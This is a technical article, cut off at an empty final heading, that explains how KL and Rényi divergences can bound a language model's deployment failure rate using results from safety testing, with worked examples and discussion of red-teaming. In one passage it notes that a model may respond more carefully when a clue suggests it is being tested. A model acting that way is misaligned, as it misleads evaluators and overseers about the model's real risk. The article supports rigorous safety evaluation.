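# Kullback–Leibler and Rényi divergences as measures of how far a safety evaluation generalises to deployment

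## What a safety evaluation measures and what deployment changes

The Kullback–Leibler and Rényi divergences are measures from information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. They are zero when the two distributions are identical and grow as the distributions move apart. Before releasing a language model, its developer tests it on selected situations, but the public then uses it in situations that nobody selected. The failure rate in testing is evidence about the failure rate in use only to the extent that the two sets of situations are similar. A divergence quantifies the difference between them, and certain inequalities then bound how much higher the failure rate can be in use than in testing.

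### Counting failures

A language model produces a response to a context, which is everything the model receives beforehand: the user's prompt, the conversation so far, instructions from the service's operator, and any results from search engines or other tools. An evaluation also needs a rule for deciding which context–response pairs are unsafe. The set of unsafe pairs is called the failure event, written A. For example, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to score each response's harmfulness from 0 to 1 and counted a score of 0.75 or more as a failure. A stricter rule would enlarge A and raise the same model's failure rate, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rule.

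Chance affects the response as well as the choice of context, because a model assigns probabilities to possible responses and most services draw from those probabilities at random. The same request can therefore get a refusal one time and a dangerous answer the next. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to several open models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it chose the most likely word at every step. When the researchers drew 10,000 random responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced a harmful response at least once. For many of these requests, a harmful response was unlikely on any single draw, so testing one response per request would usually have missed it.

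The evaluation distribution, Q, is the probability distribution of the context–response pairs that occur in testing. One can write it in two steps,

Q(context, response) = Q(context) × Q(response | context),

where the first factor describes how the testers pick contexts and the second describes how the model responds to them. An evaluation consists of n draws from Q, among which the testers count k failures. The true failure rate in testing is q = Q(A), and k/n is an estimate of it. The deployment distribution, P, is the corresponding distribution of pairs in real use, and the failure rate there is p = P(A). Users and regulators care about p, whereas the evaluation measures q.

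A count of failures can be hard to interpret if the unit is unclear. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines a figure that the AI company Anthropic published with its model Claude 2. The model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. Treating these as four failures in 328 trials gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters to them, but readers cannot calculate it from the published numbers.

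### What a clean test establishes

Often k is zero, meaning the testers saw no failure in n independent trials. Such a test is called clean. The obvious estimate of q is then 0/n, which is zero, and the usual textbook margin of error around it is also zero. Together these would imply that the model certainly never fails, which no finite number of trials can establish. Medical researchers met the same problem earlier, in small trials with no complications. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1997 warning from emergency medicine that the normal approximation behind that margin can be unreliable when an event is rare or absent from the data.

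The way out is to ask which values of q would make a clean result surprising. If every trial fails with probability q, independently of the others, all n trials pass with probability (1 − q)^n. This probability falls as q rises. The 95% upper limit, U, is the value of q at which it has fallen to 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When U is small, ln(1 − U) ≈ −U, so U ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients without a complication. The exact calculation is older. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces limits of this kind to Clopper and Pearson in 1934, and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983.

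Under this rule, a run without failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, limits q to about 0.57%, or one failure in 174. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 takes about 2,995 trials without a failure. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives this figure for errors in reading financial documents, but it holds for any yes-or-no failure. Each further tenfold reduction in the limit takes ten times as many trials.

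The running example here is a developer who ran 100,000 independent trials and saw no failure. The rule of three gives q a 95% upper limit of about 0.00003, or one failure in roughly 33,000 trials. The 95% means that if q were above this limit, a test of this size would finish without a failure less than 5% of the time. Smaller rates remain possible. By Kaur's figures, a model that fails on average once in 100,000 trials would finish such a test without a failure 37% of the time.

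Rates this small matter because so many people use these systems. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that its products reach more than one billion weekly active users. If each user had one exchange with a model per week and the failure rate were 0.00003, about 30,000 responses a week would be unsafe.

The calculation depends heavily on the trials being independent. Test writers commonly produce prompts in families, by filling in a template or rewording an original, and a model that handles one prompt in a family safely will probably handle the others safely too. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within it. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 100,000 trials of the running example would then count as about 29,000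 independent trials, and the limit on q would rise from 0.00003 to about 0.0001. Kaur treats the correction as a first approximation and prefers to model the clustering itself, but either method weakens the limit. The trials in the running example are independent, so its limit remains 0.00003.

### The missing premise

That limit applies only to Q, because all 100,000 pairs came from the evaluation distribution and the derivation does not use P. A clean test alone places no limit on p, however large n is, because the failures may lie in contexts that occur in deployment but hardly ever in the test.

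A claim about deployment therefore needs a further premise that links P to Q. The crudest is that they are identical, so p = q. A more modest premise is that they are not too far apart. If no context–response pair is more than ten times as likely in deployment as in testing, then p is at most 10q, or about 0.0003 in the running example. A bound on a KL or Rényi divergence also limits how far apart P and Q are. Most of these divergences depend on an average of the likelihood ratios, and only the strictest depends on the largest ratio. Other premises are possible, such as that failure rates in past traffic will predict those in future traffic.

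Such a premise is hard to verify because nobody can observe the divergence between P and Q directly. The developer has to estimate it from test records and perhaps logged conversations. The question is whether an estimate from samples can give a limit on p that someone could act on. A company might base its decision to release an assistant to its customers on an upper limit of 0.0003, but a limit of 0.4 would be too high to be useful, even if the proof were flawless.

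### Three ways for deployment to differ

The contexts may change. Real users write in other languages, paste in long documents, carry on conversations for hours and sometimes attack the system. Kaur used two numerical measures of text similarity to compare two public lists of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real people had sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries on either measure. This is good evidence that the lists do not represent ordinary traffic, but much weaker evidence that they do not represent real attacks, because a list of attacks ought to look unlike ordinary use and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare it with.

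Small changes of context can matter as much as large ones. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. A difference in behaviour between testing and real use can also result from a change of context that is easy to miss. If a model responds more carefully when a clue suggests that it is being tested, the clue is part of its input and the model is the same in both settings.

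The model may change while the contexts stay the same. A developer might evaluate one version and release another after further training, compress the model to make it cheaper to run, or alter how much randomness goes into each response. In the two-step formula, only the second factor changes. Anyone who can run both models can compute the probability that each assigns to the same response in the same context. Users' prompts come with no such probabilities, so a change of contexts is harder to measure.

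Deployment may also change something that the records leave out. Suppose an assistant that manages files is asked to free up space and responds with a command to delete a folder. The folder holds dummy data in testing but the only copy of a firm's accounts in deployment. The context does not include the state of the file system, so the two context–response pairs are identical, even though the command is harmless in testing and very harmful in deployment. The distributions of recorded pairs could therefore be identical, and every divergence between them zero, while the rates of real harm differed widely. A is not well defined here, because the pair alone does not determine whether a failure occurred. Fixing this requires adding the state of the tool to the record of each trial, since better estimates of the divergence between the old records would still miss the difference.

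### Test sets and red-team samples

Evaluations use ordinary test sets and red-team samples, and the rule of three applies only to the test sets. For an ordinary test set, the testers fix the contexts, or a procedure for drawing them, without looking at how the model under test responds, so the share of failures estimates a rate, q, under a definite distribution. Red-team samples are test cases that people or programs searched for because they were likely to produce failures. A red-teamer tries a request, sees the model refuse, rewords the request and tries again. If 40 of 100 attempts produce failures, that result measures how well the search went, but it does not show that the model fails 40% of the time under any distribution that a user would meet.

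Evaluators also cannot count each attempt as a trial when the search finds nothing. Kaur thinks that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the answer to the last, has run one trial, and that a second trial means starting afresh with a different person or random seed. One such trial can still provide strong evidence. Kaur gives the hypothetical case of a search that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Finding nothing is then nine times as likely for an acceptable model as for a dangerous one. A fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000. The advantage depends on the gap between the search's two success rates, so a search that succeeds against 90% of both dangerous and acceptable models provides no evidence of which kind a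 model is when it fails.

The two kinds are not always distinct in practice. Testers sometimes collect prompts that caused earlier models to fail into a fixed list and run new models on it. This gives a valid rate, but for a Q that depends on the earlier searches.

A deliberate search for failures can also yield a failure rate if the searchers know how much they have changed the probability of each response. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, then multiplied each response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This technique, called importance weighting, let them estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000 for a given request from 500 samples. It worked because they could compute both probabilities for every response. A person searching by hand doesn't produce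 these probabilities, which is a problem for the developer with 100,000 clean trials. Those trials contain no failures, so they cannot directly show how much likelier the failing pairs are in deployment than in testing. The red-team samples do contain failures, but they don't show how probable each one was under either distribution.

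## Defining the KL and Rényi divergences through the density ratio

The density ratio w is how many times as likely an outcome is in deployment as in testing. The KL and Rényi divergences each summarise w in a single number, but differ in how much weight they give to its largest values.

### The density ratio

Suppose a developer sorts prompts into three kinds. Routine prompts contain ordinary questions, long-document prompts contain a pasted file, and attack prompts are written to get round the model's safeguards. The density ratio w for each kind is its share of deployment prompts divided by its share of test prompts.

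| Kind of prompt | Test share (Q) | Deployment share (P) | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.989 | 0.94 | 0.950 |
| Long-document | 0.010 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Attack | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 |

Multiplying a test probability by w gives the deployment probability. For example, the share of deployment prompts that are not routine is 0.010 × 5 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.06. The same sum over all three kinds of prompt is the average of w over the test distribution, E_Q[w]. This average is always 1 because the deployment shares add up to 1, so if some outcomes have ratios above 1, others must have ratios below 1. Here the routine prompts have a ratio below 1, but it falls only to 0.950 because they make up almost all of the test prompts.

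Simple division works whenever one can list the outcomes. Text qualifies, since every prompt is a finite string of characters. A continuous quantity, such as a numerical score, does not, because each exact value can have probability zero under both distributions and 0/0 has no meaning. The Radon–Nikodym theorem covers both cases. Bermudez, Bisson and colleagues (2025), in *Proofs for Folklore Theorems on the Radon-Nikodym Derivative*, state it for general measures. For the two distributions here, it guarantees a function w such that, for every event B,

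P(B) = ∫_B w dQ,

provided that P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. The integral adds up w over the outcomes in B, weighting each by its test probability, just as the sum for the non-routine prompts did. The function w is the Radon–Nikodym derivative, also written dP/dQ. Any two functions that satisfy the equation agree except on outcomes with a total test probability of zero, so there is essentially only one. For a continuous score, w is the height of the deployment density curve divided by the height of the test curve.

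Absolute continuity requires that anything with probability zero in testing also has probability zero in deployment. Suppose the table had a fourth row, for spoken prompts, with a test share of 0 and a deployment share of 0.001. Then w would not exist, because no number times 0 equals 0.001. By convention, the KL divergence and every Rényi divergence of order above 1 are then infinite.

A calculation that uses only outcomes from the test can miss that the divergence is infinite. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) gives an example with two outcomes that are equally likely under P, while Q puts all its probability on one of them. Averaging the squared ratio over Q gives 1/4, although the true divergence of order 2 is infinite.

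### The KL divergence

The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of w over the deployment distribution:

D(P||Q) = E_P[ln w].

In the example this is

0.94 ln 0.950 + 0.05 ln 5 + 0.01 ln 10 ≈ −0.0478 + 0.0805 + 0.0230 ≈ 0.056 nats.

Natural logarithms give results in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts them to bits. The long-document prompts contribute the largest term. The attack prompts have twice the density ratio but contribute less than a third as much, because they make up only 1% of use and the logarithm reduces a ratio of 10 to 2.3.

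The number can be interpreted as evidence for an observer who knows both sets of shares and sees a stream of prompts, but does not know whether it comes from testing or deployment. Each prompt multiplies the odds in favour of deployment by w, which adds ln w to the log odds. If the stream comes from deployment, the average gain is 0.056 nats per prompt. Starting from even odds, the observer would need roughly 54 prompts to reach odds of 20 to 1, a gain of about 3 nats. By this measure the two distributions are hard to tell apart, even though attacks are ten times as common in one as in the other.

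### The Rényi divergences

For any positive order α other than 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(P||Q) = ln(E_Q[w^α]) / (α − 1).

To compute the Rényi divergence of order α, one raises each density ratio to the power α, averages the results over the test distribution, takes the logarithm and divides by α − 1. Large ratios count for more in the average as α grows. At order 2, a ratio of 10 becomes 100 and a ratio of 5 becomes 25, so the first is 4 times the second. At order 5, they become 100,000 and 3,125, so the first is 32 times the second.

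At order 2 the average in the example is 0.893 + 0.250 + 0.100 = 1.243, and its logarithm is 0.218. This order has a second interpretation. Because E_Q[w] = 1, the average of w² equals 1 plus the average of (w − 1)². Statisticians call the average of (w − 1)² the chi-squared divergence, χ², and it is also the variance of the density ratio over test prompts. Hence

D_2(P||Q) = ln(1 + χ²).

Here χ² is 0.243. Long-document prompts contribute 0.160 of this (about two-thirds), attack prompts 0.081 and routine prompts 0.002.

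Above an order of about 3.3, the attack prompts contribute more to the average than the long documents do. The attack-prompt term is 0.001 × 10^α and the long-document term is 0.010 × 5^α, so the first is larger when 2^α is greater than 10.

| Order | Divergence (nats) | Kind of prompt that contributes most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.056 | Long-document |
| 2 | 0.218 | Long-document |
| 5 | 1.22 | Attack |
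| 10 | 1.79 | Attack |
| 100 | 2.26 | Attack |
| ∞ (max-divergence) | 2.30 | Attack alone |

The formula gives 0/0 at order 1, but it has a limit as α approaches 1. When α is close to 1, w^α is approximately w + (α − 1) w ln w. The average of this over Q is 1 + (α − 1) E_Q[w ln w], and the logarithm of that is approximately (α − 1) E_Q[w ln w]. Dividing by α − 1 leaves E_Q[w ln w]. Weighting by w turns an average over Q into an average over P, so this is E_P[ln w], the KL divergence.

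As α goes to infinity, the largest ratio dominates and the divergence approaches the logarithm of that ratio. This limit, the max-divergence, is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 in the example. It would be the same if long-document prompts were three times as common in deployment as in testing instead of five times, because it depends only on the largest ratio. For continuous quantities, the largest ratio means the largest after excluding outcomes with a total probability of zero.

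Rényi derived the family in 1961, in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, by finding which formulas satisfy a set of properties that a measure of information should have. Two of these properties were that the information from independent parts should add and that the total should be some kind of average of the log ratios of the individual outcomes. Such an average is found by applying an increasing function g to each log ratio, taking the weighted mean and then applying the inverse of g. Additivity requires that adding a constant to every log ratio adds the same constant to the average, and only linear and exponential functions g do this. A linear g gives the KL divergence and an exponential g gives the divergence of order α. The postulates also allow orders of zero and below, which Rényi did not consider reasonable measures of information.

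### Why a higher order never gives a lower value

The values in the last table rise with the order, and this holds for any two distributions. Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2026), in *Sibson α-Mutual Information and its Variational Representations*, give an equivalent formula that averages over deployment instead of testing:

D_α(P||Q) = ln(E_P[w^(α−1)]) / (α − 1).

e raised to the power D_α is a generalised mean of the density ratio over deployment prompts. It is the geometric mean (1.06) at order 1, the ordinary mean (1.24) at order 2, and the maximum (10) at order infinity. By Jensen's inequality, this mean never falls as the order rises, so the divergence never falls either.

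Van Erven and Harremoës prove that a finite Rényi divergence has the same value at every order exactly when P is Q restricted to some event. Suppose a test divides its prompts equally among ten languages, while deployment uses only one of them and is otherwise identical. Every prompt that occurs in deployment then has a ratio of 10, and the divergence is ln 10 at every order. The three-prompt example has the same max-divergence but a KL divergence of only 0.056, because just 1% of its deployment prompts have a ratio of 10.

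An upper bound on the divergence at one order therefore also applies at every lower order, but the divergence at a higher order can be infinite even when it is small at a lower one. van Erven and Harremoës compare a double exponential distribution, with density e^(−2|x|), to a standard normal distribution. The KL divergence is only about 0.17 nats, but the divergence is infinite at every order above 1, because the double exponential has heavier tails and the density ratio grows too fast far from the centre. They therefore define the divergence of order 1 as a limit from below, since the limit from above does not always equal the KL divergence.

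### Merging outcomes

If the developer combines long-document and attack prompts into one "unusual" category, leaving routine prompts as the only other category, the unusual prompts have a test share of 0.011 and a deployment share of 0.06, so their ratio is 5.45. The KL divergence falls from 0.0557 to 0.0540, the Rényi divergence of order 2 from 0.218 to 0.199, and the max-divergence from 2.30 to 1.70. These decreases illustrate the data-processing inequality, the theorem that no summary or classification of the outcomes can increase a divergence.

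This happens because merging replaces several ratios with their average, weighted by test shares. The 5.45 is the weighted average of 5 and 10. When α is above 1, the curve w^α bends upwards, so the power of an average is never more than the average of the powers. Merging therefore never raises E_Q[w^α]. The function w ln w also bends upwards, so merging never raises KL either. The inequality extends to random processing if the process is the same under both distributions.

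A language model is a random process of this kind, since it turns contexts into responses. If the same model runs in testing and deployment, the responses alone diverge no more than the contexts do. The context–response pairs diverge exactly as much as the contexts, because w for a pair equals w for its context. Sorting pairs into failures and non-failures is also a summary, so the divergence between the failure rates in testing and deployment is at most the divergence between P and Q, which puts limits on the deployment failure rate.

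Because the three kinds of prompt summarise the prompts' full text, the inequality makes 0.056 only a lower limit on the KL divergence between the distributions of full prompts. For example, attack prompts as a group may be ten times as common in deployment while one particular attack is a thousand times as common. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the divergences over all possible finite classifications approach the full divergence, so a developer could get as close as desired with fine enough categories. But no single classification shows how large the remaining gap is, so it can't provide the upper limit that a safety argument needs.

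### The two directions

Swapping P and Q usually changes a divergence. In the example, D(P||Q) is 0.056 nats and D(Q||P) is 0.032. The max-divergence differs much more between the two directions. It is 2.30 from P to Q, because attack prompts are ten times as common in deployment as in testing, and 0.051 from Q to P, because no kind of prompt is more than about 5% more common in testing than in deployment.

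P||Q is the direction that matters here. A model's failures are a problem when deployment contains many more of the failing cases than the test did, and w is large for those cases. The reverse divergence is large when the test contains many cases that rarely occur in use, which wastes effort but does not hide failures. It can also be finite when P||Q is infinite, as with spoken prompts that occur in deployment but never in testing. Only the Rényi divergence of order 1/2 always has the same value in both directions.

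### Independent parts and the chain rule

Suppose a conversation contains ten prompts, each drawn independently with the shares in the first table. The probability of the conversation is the product of the prompts' probabilities, so its density ratio is the product of their ten ratios, as Bermudez and colleagues prove for independent distributions in general. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so every divergence is ten times its value for one prompt. The KL divergence becomes 0.56, the order-2 Rényi divergence becomes 2.18, and the max-divergence becomes 23.0, which corresponds to a ratio of ten billion for a conversation made up entirely of attacks. A modest divergence for one prompt can therefore become very large for a long conversation, so a divergence means little unless the reader knows whether it was calculated per prompt or per conversation.

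A response is not independent of its context, and here the KL divergence has a convenient property that the Rényi divergences lack. The density ratio of a context–response pair is

w(context, response) = w(context) × w(response | context).

Taking logarithms and averaging over deployment gives the chain rule:

D(P||Q) = D(P_context||Q_context) + E_P[D(P_response|context||Q_response|context)].

The first term measures the change in contexts, and the second measures the change in the model's behaviour within each context, averaged over the contexts that occur in deployment. The rule is exact, and the second term is zero if the model has not changed.

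Suppose the developer compresses the model after testing it. The original complied with 1% of attack prompts and the compressed version complies with 5%, while responses to other prompts are unchanged. The KL divergence between the two versions' responses to an attack prompt is 0.041. Attack prompts are 1% of deployment, so they add only 0.0004 to the total, raising it from 0.0557 to 0.0561. The KL divergence barely changes despite the fivefold rise in compliance with attacks, because attack prompts are so rare.

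Rényi divergences have no equally simple rule, because the logarithm comes after the average. One can still separate the contexts from the responses, but the contexts then need weights proportional to P^α × Q^(1−α) instead of the deployment or test shares. At order 2 the weights are 0.72 for routine prompts, 0.20 for long-document prompts and 0.08 for attack prompts. These weights are used to average e^((α−1)D_α), where D_α is the divergence between responses in each context. In the compression example, including the responses raises the divergence of order 2 from 0.218 to 0.231. This increase of 0.013 is more than eight times what averaging the response divergences over deployment would give.

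*Chain rules for quantum channels* (Berta and Tomamichel, 2022) gives a simpler rule, that a Rényi divergence between pairs is at most the divergence between contexts plus the largest divergence between responses in any single context. For the compressed model, this bound at order 2 is 0.218 + 0.150 = 0.368, well above the true 0.231. The bound is exact for the max-divergence, which rises from ln 10 to ln 50, because the response that has become five times as likely occurs in the contexts that have become ten times as common. If the same change had affected only routine prompts, the largest ratio would have stayed at 10, but the bound would still have allowed 50.

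The corresponding rule also fails for Rényi entropy, which measures how spread out a single distribution is. *Entropic measures of quantum information* (2026) gives an example in which one variable equals 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. A second variable has a fixed value when the first is 0, and eight equally likely values when it is 1. At order 3, the entropy of the pair is 0.61 nats, but the entropies of the two parts add up to 0.98. Inequalities that change the order between terms hold in general, but each use of one gives up some of the order, which the survey describes as a serious drawback for many applications. Splitting a long conversation into turns would run into the same problem, since it requires applying the rule many times.

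### Two normal distributions

In the three-prompt example the divergence levels off at ln 10. For many continuous distributions it never levels off. Suppose a classifier gives each prompt a hostility score, and the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in testing and a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1 in deployment. Dividing one density by the other gives w = e^(μx − μ²/2) for a score of x. The average of e^(αμx) over the test scores is e^(α²μ²/2), so E_Q[w^α] = e^(α(α−1)μ²/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives

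D_α(P||Q) = αμ²/2.

The divergence is proportional to the order. If μ = 1, it is 0.5 at order 1, 1 at order 2 and 5 at order 10. The max-divergence is infinite, because w rises without limit as the score rises.

A difference in spread can cause more trouble than a difference in means. Van Erven and Harremoës give a general formula for the Rényi divergence between two normal distributions, which is finite only if (1 − α) times the variance of P plus α times the variance of Q is positive. Suppose the means are equal but the scores have variance 1.5 in deployment and 1 in testing. The KL divergence is then 0.047, lower than in the three-prompt example, and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 0.144. From order 3 upwards, the Rényi divergence is infinite. A moderate increase in variance therefore makes high orders useless, even though the KL divergence is small.

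### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. It is at most 1, and equals 1 only when the two distributions have no outcomes in common. In the three-prompt example it is 0.049, the fall in the share of routine prompts. Some authors, including van Erven and Harremoës, use a version that is twice as large, so formulas from different sources may not match.

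Total variation depends on differences between probabilities, while the KL and Rényi divergences depend on ratios, which matters when events are rare. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 and a rise from 0.500 to 0.509 contribute equally to total variation, because both are differences of 0.009, but the first contributes 500 times as much to the chi-squared divergence. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. In the example this bound is 0.167, more than three times the actual total variation.

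Wasserstein distance measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. It therefore needs a distance between outcomes, which the KL and Rényi divergences do not use. In the example, 0.040 of the probability must move from routine to long-document prompts and 0.009 from routine to attack prompts. If both moves have length 1, the Wasserstein distance is 0.049. If the move to attack prompts has length 10 instead, the distance is 0.13, although the shares are the same.

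This can be an advantage when the distance between prompts reflects how the model behaves. If every deployment prompt differed from some test prompt by a single comma, the KL divergence could be infinite while the Wasserstein distance was tiny. But the rewording results of Angell and colleagues show that prompts with similar wording can differ greatly in risk.

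## From a divergence to a limit on the deployment failure rate

A developer who knows the divergence of deployment from testing can turn a limit on the test failure rate, q, into a limit on the deployment failure rate, p. The limit on p depends heavily on the order of the divergence. If q is 0.0001% and the divergence is 0.5 nats, the limit on p is about 5% at order 1 and about 0.00016% at infinite order.

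Suppose the developer knows the divergence exactly. This is a generous assumption, since *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) proves that no Rényi divergence of order above 1 is even "weakly evaluable" from samples.

### The KL limit

By the data-processing inequality, sorting pairs into failures and non-failures cannot increase the KL divergence. The two outcomes have probabilities p and 1 − p under P, and q and 1 − q under Q, so

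p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ D(P||Q).

The left side is zero when p = q and grows as p rises above q. The KL limit is the largest p that satisfies the inequality. No simple formula gives this p, but a computer can find it by trial and error.

If q = 0.000001 and D(P||Q) = 0.5, then at p = 0.05 the first term is 0.05 × ln 50,000 ≈ 0.541 and the second is about −0.049. The left side is therefore 0.492, just within the limit, and the left side reaches 0.5 at p = 0.0507. A KL divergence of 0.5 nats thus allows a failure rate of about 5%, roughly 50,000 times the rate in testing.

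More testing lowers the limit only slowly, because q enters the inequality mainly through its logarithm. For example, reducing q from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² lowers the limit from 5.1% to 2.2%.

The limit disappears once the divergence reaches ln(1/q), which is 13.8 nats when q is one in a million. P could then be Q restricted to the failure event, which would make every response in deployment a failure. Long conversations can reach this level because divergences add over independent prompts. In the previous section's example with three kinds of prompt, the KL divergence was 0.0557 nats per prompt, so it would reach 13.8 nats in a conversation of 248 prompts. An evaluation failure rate of one in a million such conversations would put no limit on the rate in deployment.

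Testers do not know q, but a test with no failures gives them a 95% upper limit on it. Because the limit on p rises with q, substituting that upper limit for q gives a 95% upper limit on p.

Pinsker's inequality is a more familiar way to get from KL to a limit on the failure rate, but it is worse for rare failures. It limits the total variation between P and Q, and p is at most q plus the total variation. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the second fact to limit how often a screen for AI-written text raises an alert when the documents change. The paper adds that this bound can be calculated only with a justified upper limit on the total variation, and that a small deployment sample is not enough to justify one without further assumptions.

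At 0.5 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to √(0.5/2) = 0.5, so it limits p to about 50%, ten times the KL limit. The inequality has to hold for every event, and it is nearly exact for small shifts in events with a probability near one half. Its limit on the shift doesn't depend on the starting probability, so it is loose for rare events, because raising a probability by 0.05 takes much more divergence when it starts at one in a million than when it starts at one half.

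### A shift that attains the KL limit

No proof could lower the 5% limit, because some deployment distributions reach it. One example is Q with the probability of every failing pair multiplied by about 50,700 and the probability of every other pair multiplied by 0.949. The probabilities still add to 1. The density ratio has one value for failures and another for everything else, so sorting the pairs into those two groups loses no information. The KL divergence is exactly 0.5 nats, and the failure rate is 5.07%.

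Something like this could happen if one test interaction in a million contained a successful attack and the attack then spread online until it made up 5% of use. A developer who knows only q and the KL divergence cannot rule this out.

The KL divergence stays small despite such a large ratio because the logarithm of 50,700 is only 10.8, and about 5% of that is 0.55 nats. Higher-order divergences are much larger for the same shift, at 7.85 nats for order 2 and 10.8 nats for the max-divergence. A developer who knew that either of these was 0.5 nats could rule out the shift.

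Most shifts of 0.5 nats raise the failure rate far less than the KL limit allows. One example is the earlier shift in the mean hostility score from 0 in testing to 1 in deployment. If the model fails on exactly the most hostile one-millionth of test prompts, its failure rate in deployment is 0.0087%. The KL limit of 5% is nearly 600 times higher because it must also hold for shifts that add probability only to the prompts that fail.

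### The Rényi limits

The deployment failure rate is an average over the test distribution, p = E_Q[w × 1_A], where w is the density ratio and 1_A equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product. For non-negative quantities X and Y, and any α and β above 1 with 1/α + 1/β = 1,

E[XY] ≤ (E[X^α])^(1/α) × (E[Y^β])^(1/β).

Let X be w and Y be 1_A. Raising 1_A to a power leaves it unchanged, so its average is q, and 1/β equals (α − 1)/α. Hence

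p ≤ (E_Q[w^α])^(1/α) × q^((α−1)/α).

By the definition of the Rényi divergence, E_Q[w^α] = e^((α−1)D_α). Substituting this gives the Rényi limit:

p ≤ (q × e^(D_α))^((α−1)/α).

At order 2 the exponent is 1/2, so the limit is the square root of q × e^(D_2). At order 10 the exponent is 0.9. As the order goes to infinity, the exponent approaches 1 and leaves the max-divergence limit,

p ≤ q × e^(D_∞).

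This is the earlier rule that p is at most 10q when no density ratio exceeds 10, with e^(D_∞) in place of 10. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that e^(D_∞) is the least upper bound on P(B)/Q(B) over all events B. A developer who does not know which pairs are failures therefore cannot safely use a smaller multiplier.

The table below gives the limits for a divergence of 0.5 nats. The last column is the number of failure-free trials needed to show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.0001, calculated with the rule of three.

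| Order whose divergence is 0.5 nats | Limit on p when q = 0.000001 | Clean trials needed to show p < 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 5.1% | about 10^2,176 |
| 2 | 0.13% | about 500 million |
| 10 | 0.0006% | about 140,000 |
| ∞ (max-divergence) | 0.00016% | about 50,000 |

At infinite order, p can be at most 1.65 times q, so the developer needs to show only that q is below 0.00006. At order 2, q has to be below 0.000000006, because the limit on p is proportional to the square root of q, so lowering it tenfold requires a hundredfold reduction in q. At order 1, no possible amount of testing would suffice.

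A slightly sharper Rényi limit comes from applying the data-processing inequality to the two outcomes, as for KL:

p^α q^(1−α) + (1 − p)^α (1 − q)^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)D_α).

Hölder's inequality gives the same result without the second term on the left. Keeping that term at order 2 gives p ≤ q + √(q(1 − q)(e^(D_2) − 1)), which lowers the limit in the table from 0.13% to 0.081% and the number of trials from about 500 million to about 190 million. At order 10 the improvement is about 0.1%. Like the KL limit, this sharper limit is the best possible, because a shift can attain it by multiplying the probabilities of all failing pairs by one constant and those of all other pairs by another.

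### The same shift at different orders

The four cases in the table are separate assumptions about the shift, not four measurements of one shift. For a given shift, the divergence never falls as the order rises, so an order-10 divergence of 0.5 is much more informative than a KL divergence of 0.5. For most shifts, the order-10 divergence is well above the KL divergence, which raises the high-order limits.

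The next table keeps q at one in a million but uses the actual divergences of two shifts. One is the change in the shares of routine, long-document and attack prompts, assuming nothing else changes. The other is the one-unit rise in the mean hostility score.

| Order | Prompt shares: divergence | Prompt shares: limit on p | Hostility scores: divergence | Hostility scores: limit on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
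| 1 (KL) | 0.056 | 0.71% | 0.5 | 5.1% |
| 2 | 0.218 | 0.11% | 1 | 0.16% |
| 5 | 1.22 | 0.0042% | 2.5 | 0.012% |
| 10 | 1.79 | 0.0020% | 5 | 0.036% |
| ∞ | 2.30 | 0.0010% | ∞ | none |

For the prompt shares, the limit keeps falling even though the divergence rises from 0.056 to 2.30. The final limit of 0.0010% is exact if every failure involves an attack prompt, because attack prompts are ten times as common in deployment.

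For the hostility scores, the limit falls until about order 5 and then rises. The max-divergence is infinite, so it gives no limit. An intermediate order gives a limit of 0.012%, which is close to the worst case of 0.0087% for this shift. The best order therefore depends on the shift, even for a developer who knows every divergence exactly.

### Rare events in engineering

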